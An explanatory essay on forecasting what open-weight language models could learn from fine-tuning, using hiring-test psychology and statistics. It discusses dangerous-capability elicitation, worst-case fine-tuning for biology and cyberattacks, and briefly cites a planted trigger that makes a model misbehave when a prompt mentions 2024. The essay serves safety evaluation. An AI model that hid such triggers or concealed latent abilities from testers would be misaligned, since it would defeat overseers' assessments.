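# Can a Small Set of Tests Predict What an AI Model Could Learn from Fine-Tuning?

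## Testing a model before it is trained further

Developers usually test a language model, a program that continues text, before they release it. Some also publish the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with enough computing power can then train the model further, and the result may have abilities that the first tests did not detect. Could a few cheap tests have predicted those abilities? Psychologists have studied a similar question for more than a century by examining whether the tests employers give job applicants predict job performance.

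An outsider could not have predicted from Kimi K2.5's test score alone how well it would do after further training. The Chinese company Moonshot published the model's weights on 27 January 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5* (2026) ranked it as the leading open-weight model. It scored 36.0 percent on CursorBench, a private set of programming tasks that the software company Cursor draws from its own engineers' work. Cursor then trained the model further on code, and by March the resulting model, Composer 2, scored 61.3 percent on the same tasks, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

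### How a model changes after its first training

Pre-training adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text well but often answers questions badly because nobody has yet trained it to answer them.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer supplies examples of good answers, and each step raises the probability of those answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a way to score attempts. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes the above-average attempts more likely. If one attempt in four is correct, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25. In a common version of the method, the correct attempt then gets a weight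 of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all four attempts fail, every weight is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training. Cursor put Kimi K2.5 through more pre-training on code, then a short round of SFT, then large-scale RL.

Scaffolding is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that developers build around a model. It does not change the model's weights, but it can matter as much as training. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a set of memory errors in software. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

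A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance on such tasks by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning. Benchmark scores depend on elicitation. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public programming benchmark, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 percent in Cursor's scaffolding and 73.0 percent in Moonshot's own report. Barnett and Thiergart therefore treat a test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since more effort might bring out better performance.

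### Why a forecast is wanted

The direct way to learn what a model could do after more training is to train it and test the result. This can be cheap for a single use. Luo, Tan and colleagues applied RL to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model, using about 40,000 mathematics problems. The run took 3,800 GPU hours and cost $4,500. It raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, from 28.8 to 43.1 percent.

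The cost grows with the size of the model, though. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of training after pre-training at $294,000 for DeepSeek-R1 and $535,000 for MiniMax-M1, both far larger models. The cost also grows with the number of uses, and users find more of them than any developer could try in advance. Hugging Face, a site where people share open models, counted 151,448 models that descend from Alibaba's Qwen family, as The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reported in August 2026. Constellation Research, quoting the same count, gives a rate of about 180 to 210 new Qwen descendants a day through the first seven months of the year.

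A mistake is also hard to correct once a model's weights are public. A company that serves a model over the internet can withdraw it if it turns out more capable than expected, but open weights "come with no undo button" (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the risk that some people who hold a copy may fine-tune it specifically for harmful tasks. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore want developers to consider, before release, the whole range of models that others might make from the weights, and to judge capability by what a well-resourced user could extract through fine-tuning.

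A developer who did all this would still be limited to the methods of the day, and methods improve. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in September 2024, and it scores 6.7 percent on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek trained it on worked solutions from a much larger model, which raised the score to 28.8 percent, and Luo and colleagues trained the resulting model further and reached 43.1 percent. *AgentMath* (2025) describes how these models are related. In November 2025 Xu, Zhou and their colleagues at the Chinese company Weibo started again from Alibaba's weights and reached 80.3 percent, at a cost of $7,800. Many academic teams had fine-tuned the same weights and stayed below 20 percent; one well-known method reached 6.87 percent. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Weibo group has since trained another small Qwen model to 94.3 percent on the 2026 AIME.

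One set of weights has thus led to scores from about 7 to 80 on a single benchmark, depending on who trained it and how. A forecast of what the model could learn means little unless the forecaster specifies the assumed training.

### The hiring problem

An employer tests a group of applicants, then hires and trains some of them. A year or two later, the employer compares their test scores with a measure of job performance, such as supervisors' ratings. If people with high scores tend to do better work, the test is useful for the next round of hiring. Psychologists call this a predictive design. In the quicker concurrent design, the employer tests current employees and compares their scores with their present performance.

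Such studies have found only modest predictive power. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues re-examined decades of this work and concluded that earlier statistical corrections had inflated many of the estimates, typically by 0.10 to 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. O'Shea and Luscombe list the revised figures in an article for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. Structured interviews rank first at 0.42, followed by job knowledge tests at 0.40, biographical questionnaires at 0.38, samples of actual work at 0.33 and general cognitive ability tests, which the profession had considered the best predictor for half a century, at 0.31.

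In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) formally define the corresponding problem for models. Given a set of base models and a training task T, the goal is to find a score S, computed on the base model alone, such that whenever S is higher for model i than for model j, model i also performs better after training on T. They write that no reliable method yet exists, which leaves expensive trial and error. In their data, scores on popular multiple-choice knowledge tests correlated only weakly with later performance on open-ended medical questions. Their own test, which checks whether a base model gives the better of two answers the higher probability, achieved correlations above 0.9.

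The parts of the two problems match up as follows, with Cursor's choice of a starting model as the example.

| Hiring | Model testing | Cursor's case |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Model before further training | Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Hiring test | Battery: a fixed set of tests for every model | Coding knowledge, tracking of file edits, prediction of Cursor's own code |
| Job training | Fine-tuning | More pre-training on code, SFT, RL |
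| Job performance | Later score (the criterion) | 61.3 percent on CursorBench |
| Rejected applicant | Model that nobody trains further | GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 |

Kimi K2.5 led on one of Cursor's three tests, coding knowledge, with 83.2 percent against 79.2 for GLM-5 and 68.9 for DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek V3.2 led on the other two. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on the company's systems. It ignored benchmarks of agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), reasoning that RL can change those abilities drastically. CursorBench would have favored GLM-5 over Kimi K2.5, at 42.7 percent to 36.0. We can't tell from this case whether Cursor was right to ignore that gap, because GLM-5 never went through the same training. Employers have the same problem, since they see how the people they hired turned out but not how the other applicants would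 have done. The people they hired also resemble each other more than the applicants did, which distorts the correlation between test scores and later performance (psychologists call this range restriction).

### Measures of a forecast

The figures for hiring tests are validity coefficients. A validity coefficient is the correlation between a predictor, meaning a score available beforehand, and the criterion, the later outcome. It runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Suppose five models score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a test, and the same five, in the same order, score 30, 20, 50, 40 and 60 after fine-tuning. To get the ordinary (Pearson) correlation r, take each model's distance from the average on both measures, multiply the two distances, and add up the products:

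r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²] = 800 / √(1000 × 1000) = 0.8

R squared (R²) is the share of the variation in the outcome that the forecast accounts for. With one predictor and a straight-line forecast, it is the square of r, so an r of 0.8 gives an R² of 0.64. The typical error is √(1 − R²) times as large as it would be if one guessed the average for every model. At r = 0.8, errors are therefore still 60 percent as large, and at r = 0.42, the figure for structured interviews, they are 91 percent as large. Even a small improvement is useful to an employer who hires hundreds of people, because it adds up over many decisions, but a developer deciding whether to publish one model doesn't have that advantage. R² can even fall below zero on models that weren't used to fit the forecast, which means that guessing the average would have done better.

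Sometimes only the order matters, as when a company wants the best starting model. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with its rank and then computes r. In the example it is again 0.8. Kendall's version counts pairs. Five models make ten pairs, and the test orders eight of them correctly and two wrongly, so Kendall's coefficient is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Because the two coefficients differ on the same data, comparing a Kendall figure from one paper with a Spearman figure from another is misleading. Rank measures also ignore the size of the gaps between scores, so a forecaster could get the order exactly right without foreseeing that one model would score far above the rest. If the later scores had been 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100, both rank coefficients would be 1 and Pearson's r would be 0.72.

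Two other measures serve mainly as predictors. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that came next. If those probabilities are 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Cursor used a related measure, the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities over its whole codebase. The sum allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

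Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves one of a benchmark's two problems in 20 percent of attempts and never solves the other, its expected pass@1 is 10 percent. Over five attempts, its chance of solving the first problem at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, so its expected pass@5 is about 34 percent. The second problem adds nothing at any k. Xu, Zhou and their colleagues chose their SFT models by pass@k, reasoning that RL can strengthen correct solutions only if the model sometimes produces them.

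### Where the comparison with hiring breaks down

A developer can fine-tune copies of a model for different tasks and test them before deciding whether to release it. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, its staff fine-tuned private copies for biology and for cyberattacks, then tested them. The training used OpenAI's most effective internal reinforcement learning techniques, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports OpenAI's conclusion that even these copies stayed below the company's "High" level of capability.

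Direct measurement of this kind is better than a forecast based on a correlation when a developer has the resources for it, as developers often do for the few most dangerous uses. It still covers only the uses that someone thought to try, with the methods available that year. Copying also makes prediction harder, because copies of a model can be trained differently and so the model has no single outcome to predict. For example, Cursor later trained a second product, Composer 2.5, from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint.

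The other difference, sample size, makes forecasting harder. Studies of hiring can draw on thousands of people, while a study of models may have only one or two dozen models. The correlation of 0.8 in the example comes from five cases, and its 95 percent interval runs from −0.28 to 0.99, so the test could be nearly perfect or misleading. With twenty models and the same correlation, the interval would still run from 0.55 to 0.92.

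Those intervals are also calculated as if the models were independent, which is rarely true. Developers release models in families that share data, design and training methods, and models in the same family tend to fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) links the similarity of models, as inferred from their outputs, to the failures they share. One comparison method in that paper, PhyloLM, borrows from genetics by treating a prompt as a gene and the first four characters of the model's reply as the variant of that gene. A rule of thumb from survey statistics is that n cases in groups of m, with correlation ρ within each group, are worth about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent cases for estimating an average. Twelve models from three families of four, with ρ at 0.8, are therefore worth about three and a half independent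 models.

This bears on the correlations above 0.9 that Li and colleagues found, because their sample includes whole series from Qwen and from Google's Gemma. Larger models in a series usually do better both before and after fine-tuning, so within a series, almost any test whose scores rise with size would seem to predict results after fine-tuning. Linguists have the same problem when they compare languages, since related ones such as Spanish and Italian are hardly independent evidence about grammar. *Computational Typology* (2025) splits each language's value into a part shared by its family and a part specific to that language, then estimates the correlation separately at each level. The same method would work for models, given enough families to estimate the shared part.

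## What counts as a capability the model could learn

Li and colleagues do not specify the training algorithm when they state the forecasting problem, but what a model could learn depends on it. A forecaster therefore has to specify the target task, the data, the training method and the budget.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a definition based on program length. A program here is a short script plus any prompt, training examples or weight changes it carries. A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if some program of at most b bits brings it to a score of δ. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent with no adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 percent. A program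 about 275 times longer, or roughly 150 kilobytes, raised it to 78.4 percent, and even the largest programs did not do much better. So half a kilobyte is enough to adapt Olmo3-32B to these problems if the target is 70 percent, but the researchers found no program of any length that reached 90 percent.

These figures are upper bounds on the information needed. No procedure can compute the shortest program, so failing to find a short one proves little. Program length also doesn't measure the computation used to find the program, which may be large even for a half-kilobyte prompt. A forecaster who wants to know what a team with $10,000 could do needs a budget in dollars or GPU hours instead.

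A forecast for open weights also needs a date, because methods improve. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how a developer can hire a "red team" to stand in for the people who might misuse a model and argue that the team is more skilled than those people. This argument fails for the whole research community, because no developer can hire a team to stand in for it.

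### Drawing out an ability or teaching one

Fine-tuning can elicit an ability, making a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally, or it can teach an ability the model lacked. The difference matters for safety because people with few resources can sometimes manage elicitation. It probably also matters for forecasting, because a test may detect traces of an ability already in the weights, while a taught ability depends more on training data the tester has never seen.

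RL can produce a large gain by elicitation alone. Many RL recipes include a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, show what the best solution under that penalty does to two rival behaviors, a and b. If p is a behavior's probability before training, q its probability afterwards and R its reward, then

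log[q(a)/q(b)] = log[p(a)/p(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β

Suppose a model uses a good method in 1 of every 1,000 attempts and a bad one in 500 of them, and the reward is 1 for the good method and 0 for the bad. At β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the good method over the bad one by e⁵, or about 148, but the bad method is still more than three times as common. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the good method becomes 44 times as common as the bad one. The benchmark score would rise sharply, even though the model could already use the good method before training.

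Li and Liu would say that training creates a capability if it lets the model produce something it could not practically produce before. Training might do this through search, tools or new information, for instance. They argue that the type of training method doesn't determine whether this happens. SFT on a stronger model's solutions can teach the student behavior it would never have produced, and RL can simply change how likely existing behaviors are.

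Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) try to measure the difference in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Just before the model trains on each example, they record the surprise of the correct label in bits (the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave it). They add these up, then subtract the total surprise of the same number of new labels under the finished model. If four training labels have surprises of 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits, and new labels have half a bit each under the finished model, the model has absorbed 7 − 2 = 5 bits of usable information. With random labels the result is about zero, even if the model memorizes them all, because memorizing them doesn't help it predict new ones.

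*Bits That Count* applies this measure to several model families and finds that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, sometimes only one example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and the fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, which seems like very little room for a new skill.

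Even so, nobody can cleanly separate a hidden ability from a missing one. Donoway and colleagues point out that both can score zero before training. Language models give nearly every string of text some tiny probability, so whether a model "could already" produce an answer depends on how many samples the tester is willing to draw. The bit count changes with the training algorithm. It also rises when the model learns only the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring just the answer itself.

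Testers who fine-tune a model to find hidden abilities have a similar problem, because the fine-tuning may teach the model the ability they are looking for. Redwood Research gives the example of training a model to misbehave whenever a prompt mentions 2024, which even GPT-2 (a small model from 2019) could probably learn to do. Testers can keep the training tasks different from the test tasks, but the training may then miss the hidden ability. A finding that an ability is absent can also turn out to be wrong later. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models long after release.

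A forecaster doesn't need to distinguish between the processes that could produce a model's score after fine-tuning. If the training is fixed, anyone can check the score afterwards.

### Four outcomes to predict

"The score afterwards" could still mean several different quantities. Suppose three models each go through the same fine-tuning three times, and a developer would start to worry at a score of 60.

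| Model | Start | Scores after three runs | Average final level | Average gain | Runs above 60 | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40, 42, 44 | 42 | 32 | 0 of 3 | 44 |
| B | 55 | 61, 62, 63 | 62 | 7 | 3 of 3 | 63 |
| C | 30 | 35, 38, 83 | 52 | 22 | 1 of 3 | 83 |

A company choosing a starting model for a product would pick B, which has the highest final score. A researcher asking which model benefits most from training would pick A, which has the largest gain (the final score minus the starting score). A developer worried about misuse has more reason to look at C, because an attacker may need only one of many outside attempts to succeed. Recording only whether a model crosses 60 loses the difference between 61 and 83, but that may be appropriate when a rule depends on the threshold.

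Whether a model appears to have learned an ability can also depend on when it is tested. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracks models of images and text through training and compares an ability's peak with its starting level. In one case, the training taught only category names, but a score for semantic ability on held-out data rose temporarily from about 13.9 to peaks between 15.6 and 17.7. Someone who tested the model only at the end of training could have concluded that it never acquired the ability.

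### Reliability and the noise ceiling

Model C's scores of 35, 38 and 83 are invented, but scores also vary between real runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks building new training sets to improve accuracy. Then they retrained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the data and the initial values of the added weights. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. Every improvement they had been trying to explain was smaller than that 7.7-point range. They calculated that confirming even their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs of each recipe, more than they could do. Harmfulness scores vary in a similar way. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same small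 Llama model trained on the same data could score 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

No test given before fine-tuning can predict which seed will turn out badly. The reliability of an outcome is the share of its total variance that comes from real differences between models rather than noise. If the real differences have a variance of 2 and a single run adds noise with a variance of 1, one run per model has a reliability of 2/3, or 0.67. Averaging four runs per model cuts the noise variance to 0.25 and raises the reliability to 2/2.25, or 0.89.

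In practice nobody knows the real differences, so researchers estimate reliability from agreement between runs. Here are five invented models, each with four runs split into two halves.

| Model | Average of runs 1 and 2 | Average of runs 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 60 |
| E | 80 | 80 |

The two columns correlate at 0.8, which estimates the reliability of an average of two runs. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a measurement k times as long, where r is the reliability of the original:

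R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Going from two runs to four doubles the length, so R = 1.6/1.8, or 0.89. Going down to a single run (k = ½) gives 0.67. Both values match the figures above.

The noise ceiling, the highest correlation that any predictor can be expected to reach, is the square root of reliability. The square root is used because noise in both halves of the data lowers the correlation between them, whereas only noise in the outcome lowers a perfect predictor's correlation. In the example, the ceiling is √0.89 = 0.94 for the four-run average and √0.67 = 0.82 for a single run. A test that correlates at 0.75 with single runs would therefore be close to the best possible. Dividing the squared correlation by the reliability gives the share of the predictable variation that the test captures, here 0.56/0.67, or 84 percent.

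The ceiling depends on which runs are used to estimate it. Runs that differ only in their seed measure only seed noise. If the goal is to predict what outside teams will achieve, the runs should come from different teams with different recipes, like the eighteen post-training runs, most of them RL, that Duan (2026) compares in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*. The ceiling is also affected by the sampling error of the correlation behind it, which is large with only five models. It applies to the average run, and a forecast of the best or worst run would need a separate ceiling. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret their results as an occasional collapse more than an even scatter.

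### Why gains are harder to predict

Gains come with an awkward piece of algebra. Let X be the starting score and Y the final one, with standard deviations s_X and s_Y and a correlation of r between them. The gain is Y − X. Its covariance with the start is the covariance of X and Y minus the variance of X, which is r·s_X·s_Y − s_X². Dividing by both standard deviations gives

corr(X, Y − X) = (r·s_Y − s_X) / √(s_X² + s_Y² − 2r·s_X·s_Y)

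If the scores are equally spread before and after, this simplifies to −√[(1 − r)/2]. At r = 0.8, the correlation between start and gain is −√0.1, or about −0.32. The five models used earlier to illustrate the correlation coefficient match this case exactly. From the weakest starter to the strongest, they gained 20, 0, 20, 0 and 10 points.

The starting score thus appears to predict the final score very well but the gain poorly, with higher starting scores even going with smaller gains, though the data are the same. Both forecasts have the same error in points, because subtracting the known starting score from a forecast of the final score gives a forecast of the gain. But the gains vary less than the final scores here, so the same error gives an R² of 0.64 for the final score and 0.10 for the gain. Duan also found final accuracy easier to predict than gain. A high correlation with final scores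 may therefore mostly show that models that score well before fine-tuning also score well afterward.

Measurement error makes this worse by inflating the gains of models that score low on the first test. If two models both have a true starting level of 50 and a final score of 70, but luck on the first test gives one 45 and the other 55, their measured gains are 25 and 15. Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, warned psychologists about this effect and concluded that researchers seldom have a good use for gain scores, even adjusted ones.

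Subtracting one score from the other also removes much of the reliable variation they share but keeps the noise from both. If the two scores have equal spread, equal reliability R, and correlation r, the reliability of the gain is (R − r)/(1 − r). When R is 0.9 and r is 0.8, the gain's reliability is 0.5, and its noise ceiling is 0.71, compared with 0.95 for the final level.

Other psychologists thought the condemnation went too far. Rogosa and Willett disputed what they called the standard myth that difference scores are always unreliable in a short 1983 paper, using algebra and a worked example. Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, traced the gloomy figures in textbooks to the assumption of equal spreads, which is close to the worst case. Their general formula, with λ for the starting spread divided by the final spread and subscripts for the two reliabilities,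 is

R_gain = (λR_X + R_Y/λ − 2r) / (λ + 1/λ − 2r)

Keeping both reliabilities at 0.9 and r at 0.8, the two formulas give these results:

| Final spread compared with starting spread | Correlation of start and gain | Reliability of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Half | −0.89 | 0.72 |
| Equal | −0.32 | 0.50 |
| Double | +0.45 | 0.72 |

The spread of language models' scores often differs before and after training. On a hard benchmark, every base model may start near zero and the scores then spread out with training, so the gain is almost the same as the final score and nearly as reliable. On an easy benchmark, the models all score near 100 after training, and the weakest starters gain the most because they had the most room to improve. A published correlation between a test and "improvement" is therefore hard to interpret without the spread of scores before and after training.

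Collins (1996), in *Is reliability obsolete?*, went further and questioned whether the traditional idea of reliability suits the measurement of change at all. If every model gained exactly 20 points, a tester could measure that gain very precisely, yet the reliability of the gain scores would be zero because the models' gains would not differ.

The replies show that gain scores can be sound measurements, but they don't refute Cronbach and Furby's practical advice to predict the final score from the starting score and everything else known beforehand. For a test battery, this means checking whether its scores improve the forecast for models with the same starting score. Cronbach and Furby also warned that the same test can measure different things at different stages. For example, a base model may fail a mathematics benchmark because it never states a final answer in the required form. If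 it learns that form during fine-tuning, part of its gain on the benchmark comes from better formatting.

### What the measured outcome leaves out

An outcome can be measured reliably and still be the wrong one to measure. Psychologists call a criterion deficient when it omits part of what matters, as when an employer rates salespeople on this month's sales and ignores whether customers come back. In the Greek experiment, the best of 15 fine-tuned versions scored 76.5 percent on accuracy, against 77.2 for the original model, so by that criterion the training achieved nothing. But the original models never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 recorded attempts, while the released fine-tuned ones reasoned in the language of the question about 98 percent of the time. Accuracy doesn't measure that change, which was the point of the training for a Greek speaker who wants to check the reasoning.

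Worries about dangerous abilities are usually about what people can do with a model's help, but benchmarks mostly test the model alone. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this help in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 people had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Leading models already beat experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, yet 5.2 percent of the group with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the group without.

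That result doesn't show that the models were useless. Only nine people finished the sequence, four with models and five without, and the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In cell culture, 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Measuring completion also gave no credit for partial progress, and the group with models had more people reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

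Answering benchmark questions differs from helping a novice in a laboratory in several ways. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. The models often supplied incorrect genetic sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Forty percent of the participants who could use models never uploaded an image for them to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show hand movements.

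Participants in the trial used the companies' mid-2025 models with the safety classifiers off and with no further training or special scaffolding, so the results cannot show how much more a fine-tuned model would have helped. They do show the risk of choosing a biology benchmark as the criterion. A battery might predict the benchmark score after fine-tuning almost perfectly and still be a poor predictor of how many novices would succeed in a laboratory.

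## Predicting scores after supervised fine-tuning

Before ChatGPT appeared, researchers were already looking for tests that predict a model's score after SFT. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022) studied small models such as RoBERTa, which people fine-tuned to sort sentences into categories, for example positive and negative film reviews. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read simple features of a sentence, such as its tense, from a model's internal state. Seven features at twelve layers gave 84 probe scores per model. For each of six sorting tasks, using just three of these scores to predict fine-tuned accuracy cut the typical error by 42 to 81 percent, compared with predicting from random numbers.

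That result is weaker evidence than it seems. The study had only 25 models, and 20 of them were copies of published models that the researchers had deliberately damaged by training them on scrambled text. For each task, the researchers tried all 95,284 ways to choose three of the 84 scores and kept the best. With so few models, some combinations will fit well by luck. The researchers measured errors on models left out of the fit, but they used those same errors to choose the best combination. No combination was best for more than one task. A forecaster has to choose the tests before seeing any outcomes, so later studies that fixed their predictors in advance are better evidence.

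### The same fine-tuning for every model

A fair forecast also needs outcomes that are comparable across models. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, collected the largest set of such outcomes. They fine-tuned 61 models from six families, ranging from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, separately on each of 24 benchmarks that come with their own training data. They used a method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. For each model and benchmark, they tried three learning rates (the size of the training steps), kept the version that did best on separate validation questions, and scored it on the test questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

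They then asked whether different benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The average Kendall coefficient τ between two benchmarks was 0.52 before fine-tuning and 0.76 afterwards. If there are no ties, two rankings put a share of (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs of models in the same order. On average, two benchmarks therefore ranked the same model higher in 76 percent of pairs before fine-tuning and 88 percent afterwards.

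Agreement rose after fine-tuning for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and both exceptions involve Social-IQA, a test of reasoning about social situations. For NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Average agreement across all benchmarks still rose, from 0.58 to 0.77, when Zhang and colleagues counted statistically insignificant differences between models as ties, so small test sets don't explain the early disagreement. They attribute the disagreement to some models having trained on more benchmark-like material than others. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, which takes much less compute than fine-tuning, raised the average only to 0.61.

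These figures show that the outcomes have a lot in common, but they don't test whether scores before fine-tuning predict scores after it, because both rankings in each comparison come from the same stage. Zhang and colleagues measured this overlap with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 24 benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum accounted for 70 percent of the variation before fine-tuning and 86 percent after it. Among the Qwen models alone, it accounted for 93 percent after fine-tuning.

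If the figure were 100 percent, a single number per model would be enough, and a test that measured it well would predict every outcome in the set. Even 86 percent is encouraging for anyone who wants a small set of tests. However, each model's number rises with the amount of computation spent on pre-training, so a test could predict it fairly well just by distinguishing large models from small ones. A developer worried about one dangerous skill also needs to know whether a model will be unusually good at that skill for its general strength. That information is in the remaining 14 percent, which also contains the noise.

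The choice of benchmarks also limits the result. Zhang and colleagues began with 37 benchmarks that had at least 1,000 training examples. They left out seven in which models write their own answers, mainly because of the computation required. They dropped five more because fine-tuning failed to improve more than a fifth of the models, and another because its ranking of the models before fine-tuning conflicted with those of nearly all the other benchmarks. Dropping that last one probably raised agreement before fine-tuning, which makes the reported improvement look smaller. But dropping the other five limits the result to tasks on which fine-tuning usually works, and a forecaster may not know in advance whether a new task is one of them. Of the 24 remaining benchmarks, only two require the model to write an answer. In the other 22, it only has to give the right one of several supplied answers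 the highest probability.

### Choosing the better of two answers

Most people use models for work with no answer key, such as advice or drafting. Base models do this work badly before fine-tuning, so a tester learns little by grading their attempts. Li and colleagues built their test on the idea that a base model may still pick out a good answer that it could not write. An employer might similarly ask an applicant which of two replies to an angry customer is better.

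The test, called RuDE, uses a question x, a good answer y⁺ and a flawed answer y⁻. Its formal scoring rule is

S = share of pairs for which log P(y⁺ | x) > log P(y⁻ | x)

where P is the probability that the base model gives to an answer after reading the question. A model that favors the good answer in 780 of 1,000 pairs scores 78 percent, and guessing would give about 50. In the experiments, the model sees both answers, labeled A and B in random order, after two solved examples, and has to pick the better one.

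Writing the flawed answers took the most work. Google's Gemini 3 Pro first wrote an answer meant to satisfy every item on a checklist for the question. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checked it and returned it for correction up to five times. Gemini then wrote a second answer of about the same length that failed one to five chosen items and satisfied the rest. For a doctor's question about cardiac arrest, for example, the flawed answer might recommend the wrong drug in otherwise sound advice. The test has 28,683 pairs of answers covering medicine, law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing. The researchers checked 100 pairs by hand and agreed with 92 of the labels.

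A simpler method, in which a model rewrote one passage of a good answer to introduce an error, produced a much less useful test. The rewriting left visible signs of editing. Two Qwen base models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, scored 79 and 81 percent on this test, so it barely distinguished them. On the medical part of the finished test, they scored 63 and 73 percent.

Li and colleagues gave the test to 16 base models, from 4 billion to a trillion parameters, and compared the results with the scores of their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have fine-tuned to follow users' requests. When they broke the results down by domain, the correlation exceeded 0.9 only for complex instructions.

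| Domain | Pearson correlation | 95 percent interval | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex instructions | 0.91 | 0.75 to 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Law and finance | 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Medicine | 0.67 | 0.26 to 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Creative writing | 0.62 | 0.18 to 0.85 | 0.63 |

The intervals in the table come from a standard method due to the statistician Ronald Fisher. It converts r into a quantity whose sampling error is roughly normal:

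z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.91, z is 1.53. With 16 models the standard error is 1/√13, or 0.28, so the 95 percent limits for z are 0.98 and 2.07. Converting these back to correlations gives 0.75 and 0.97.

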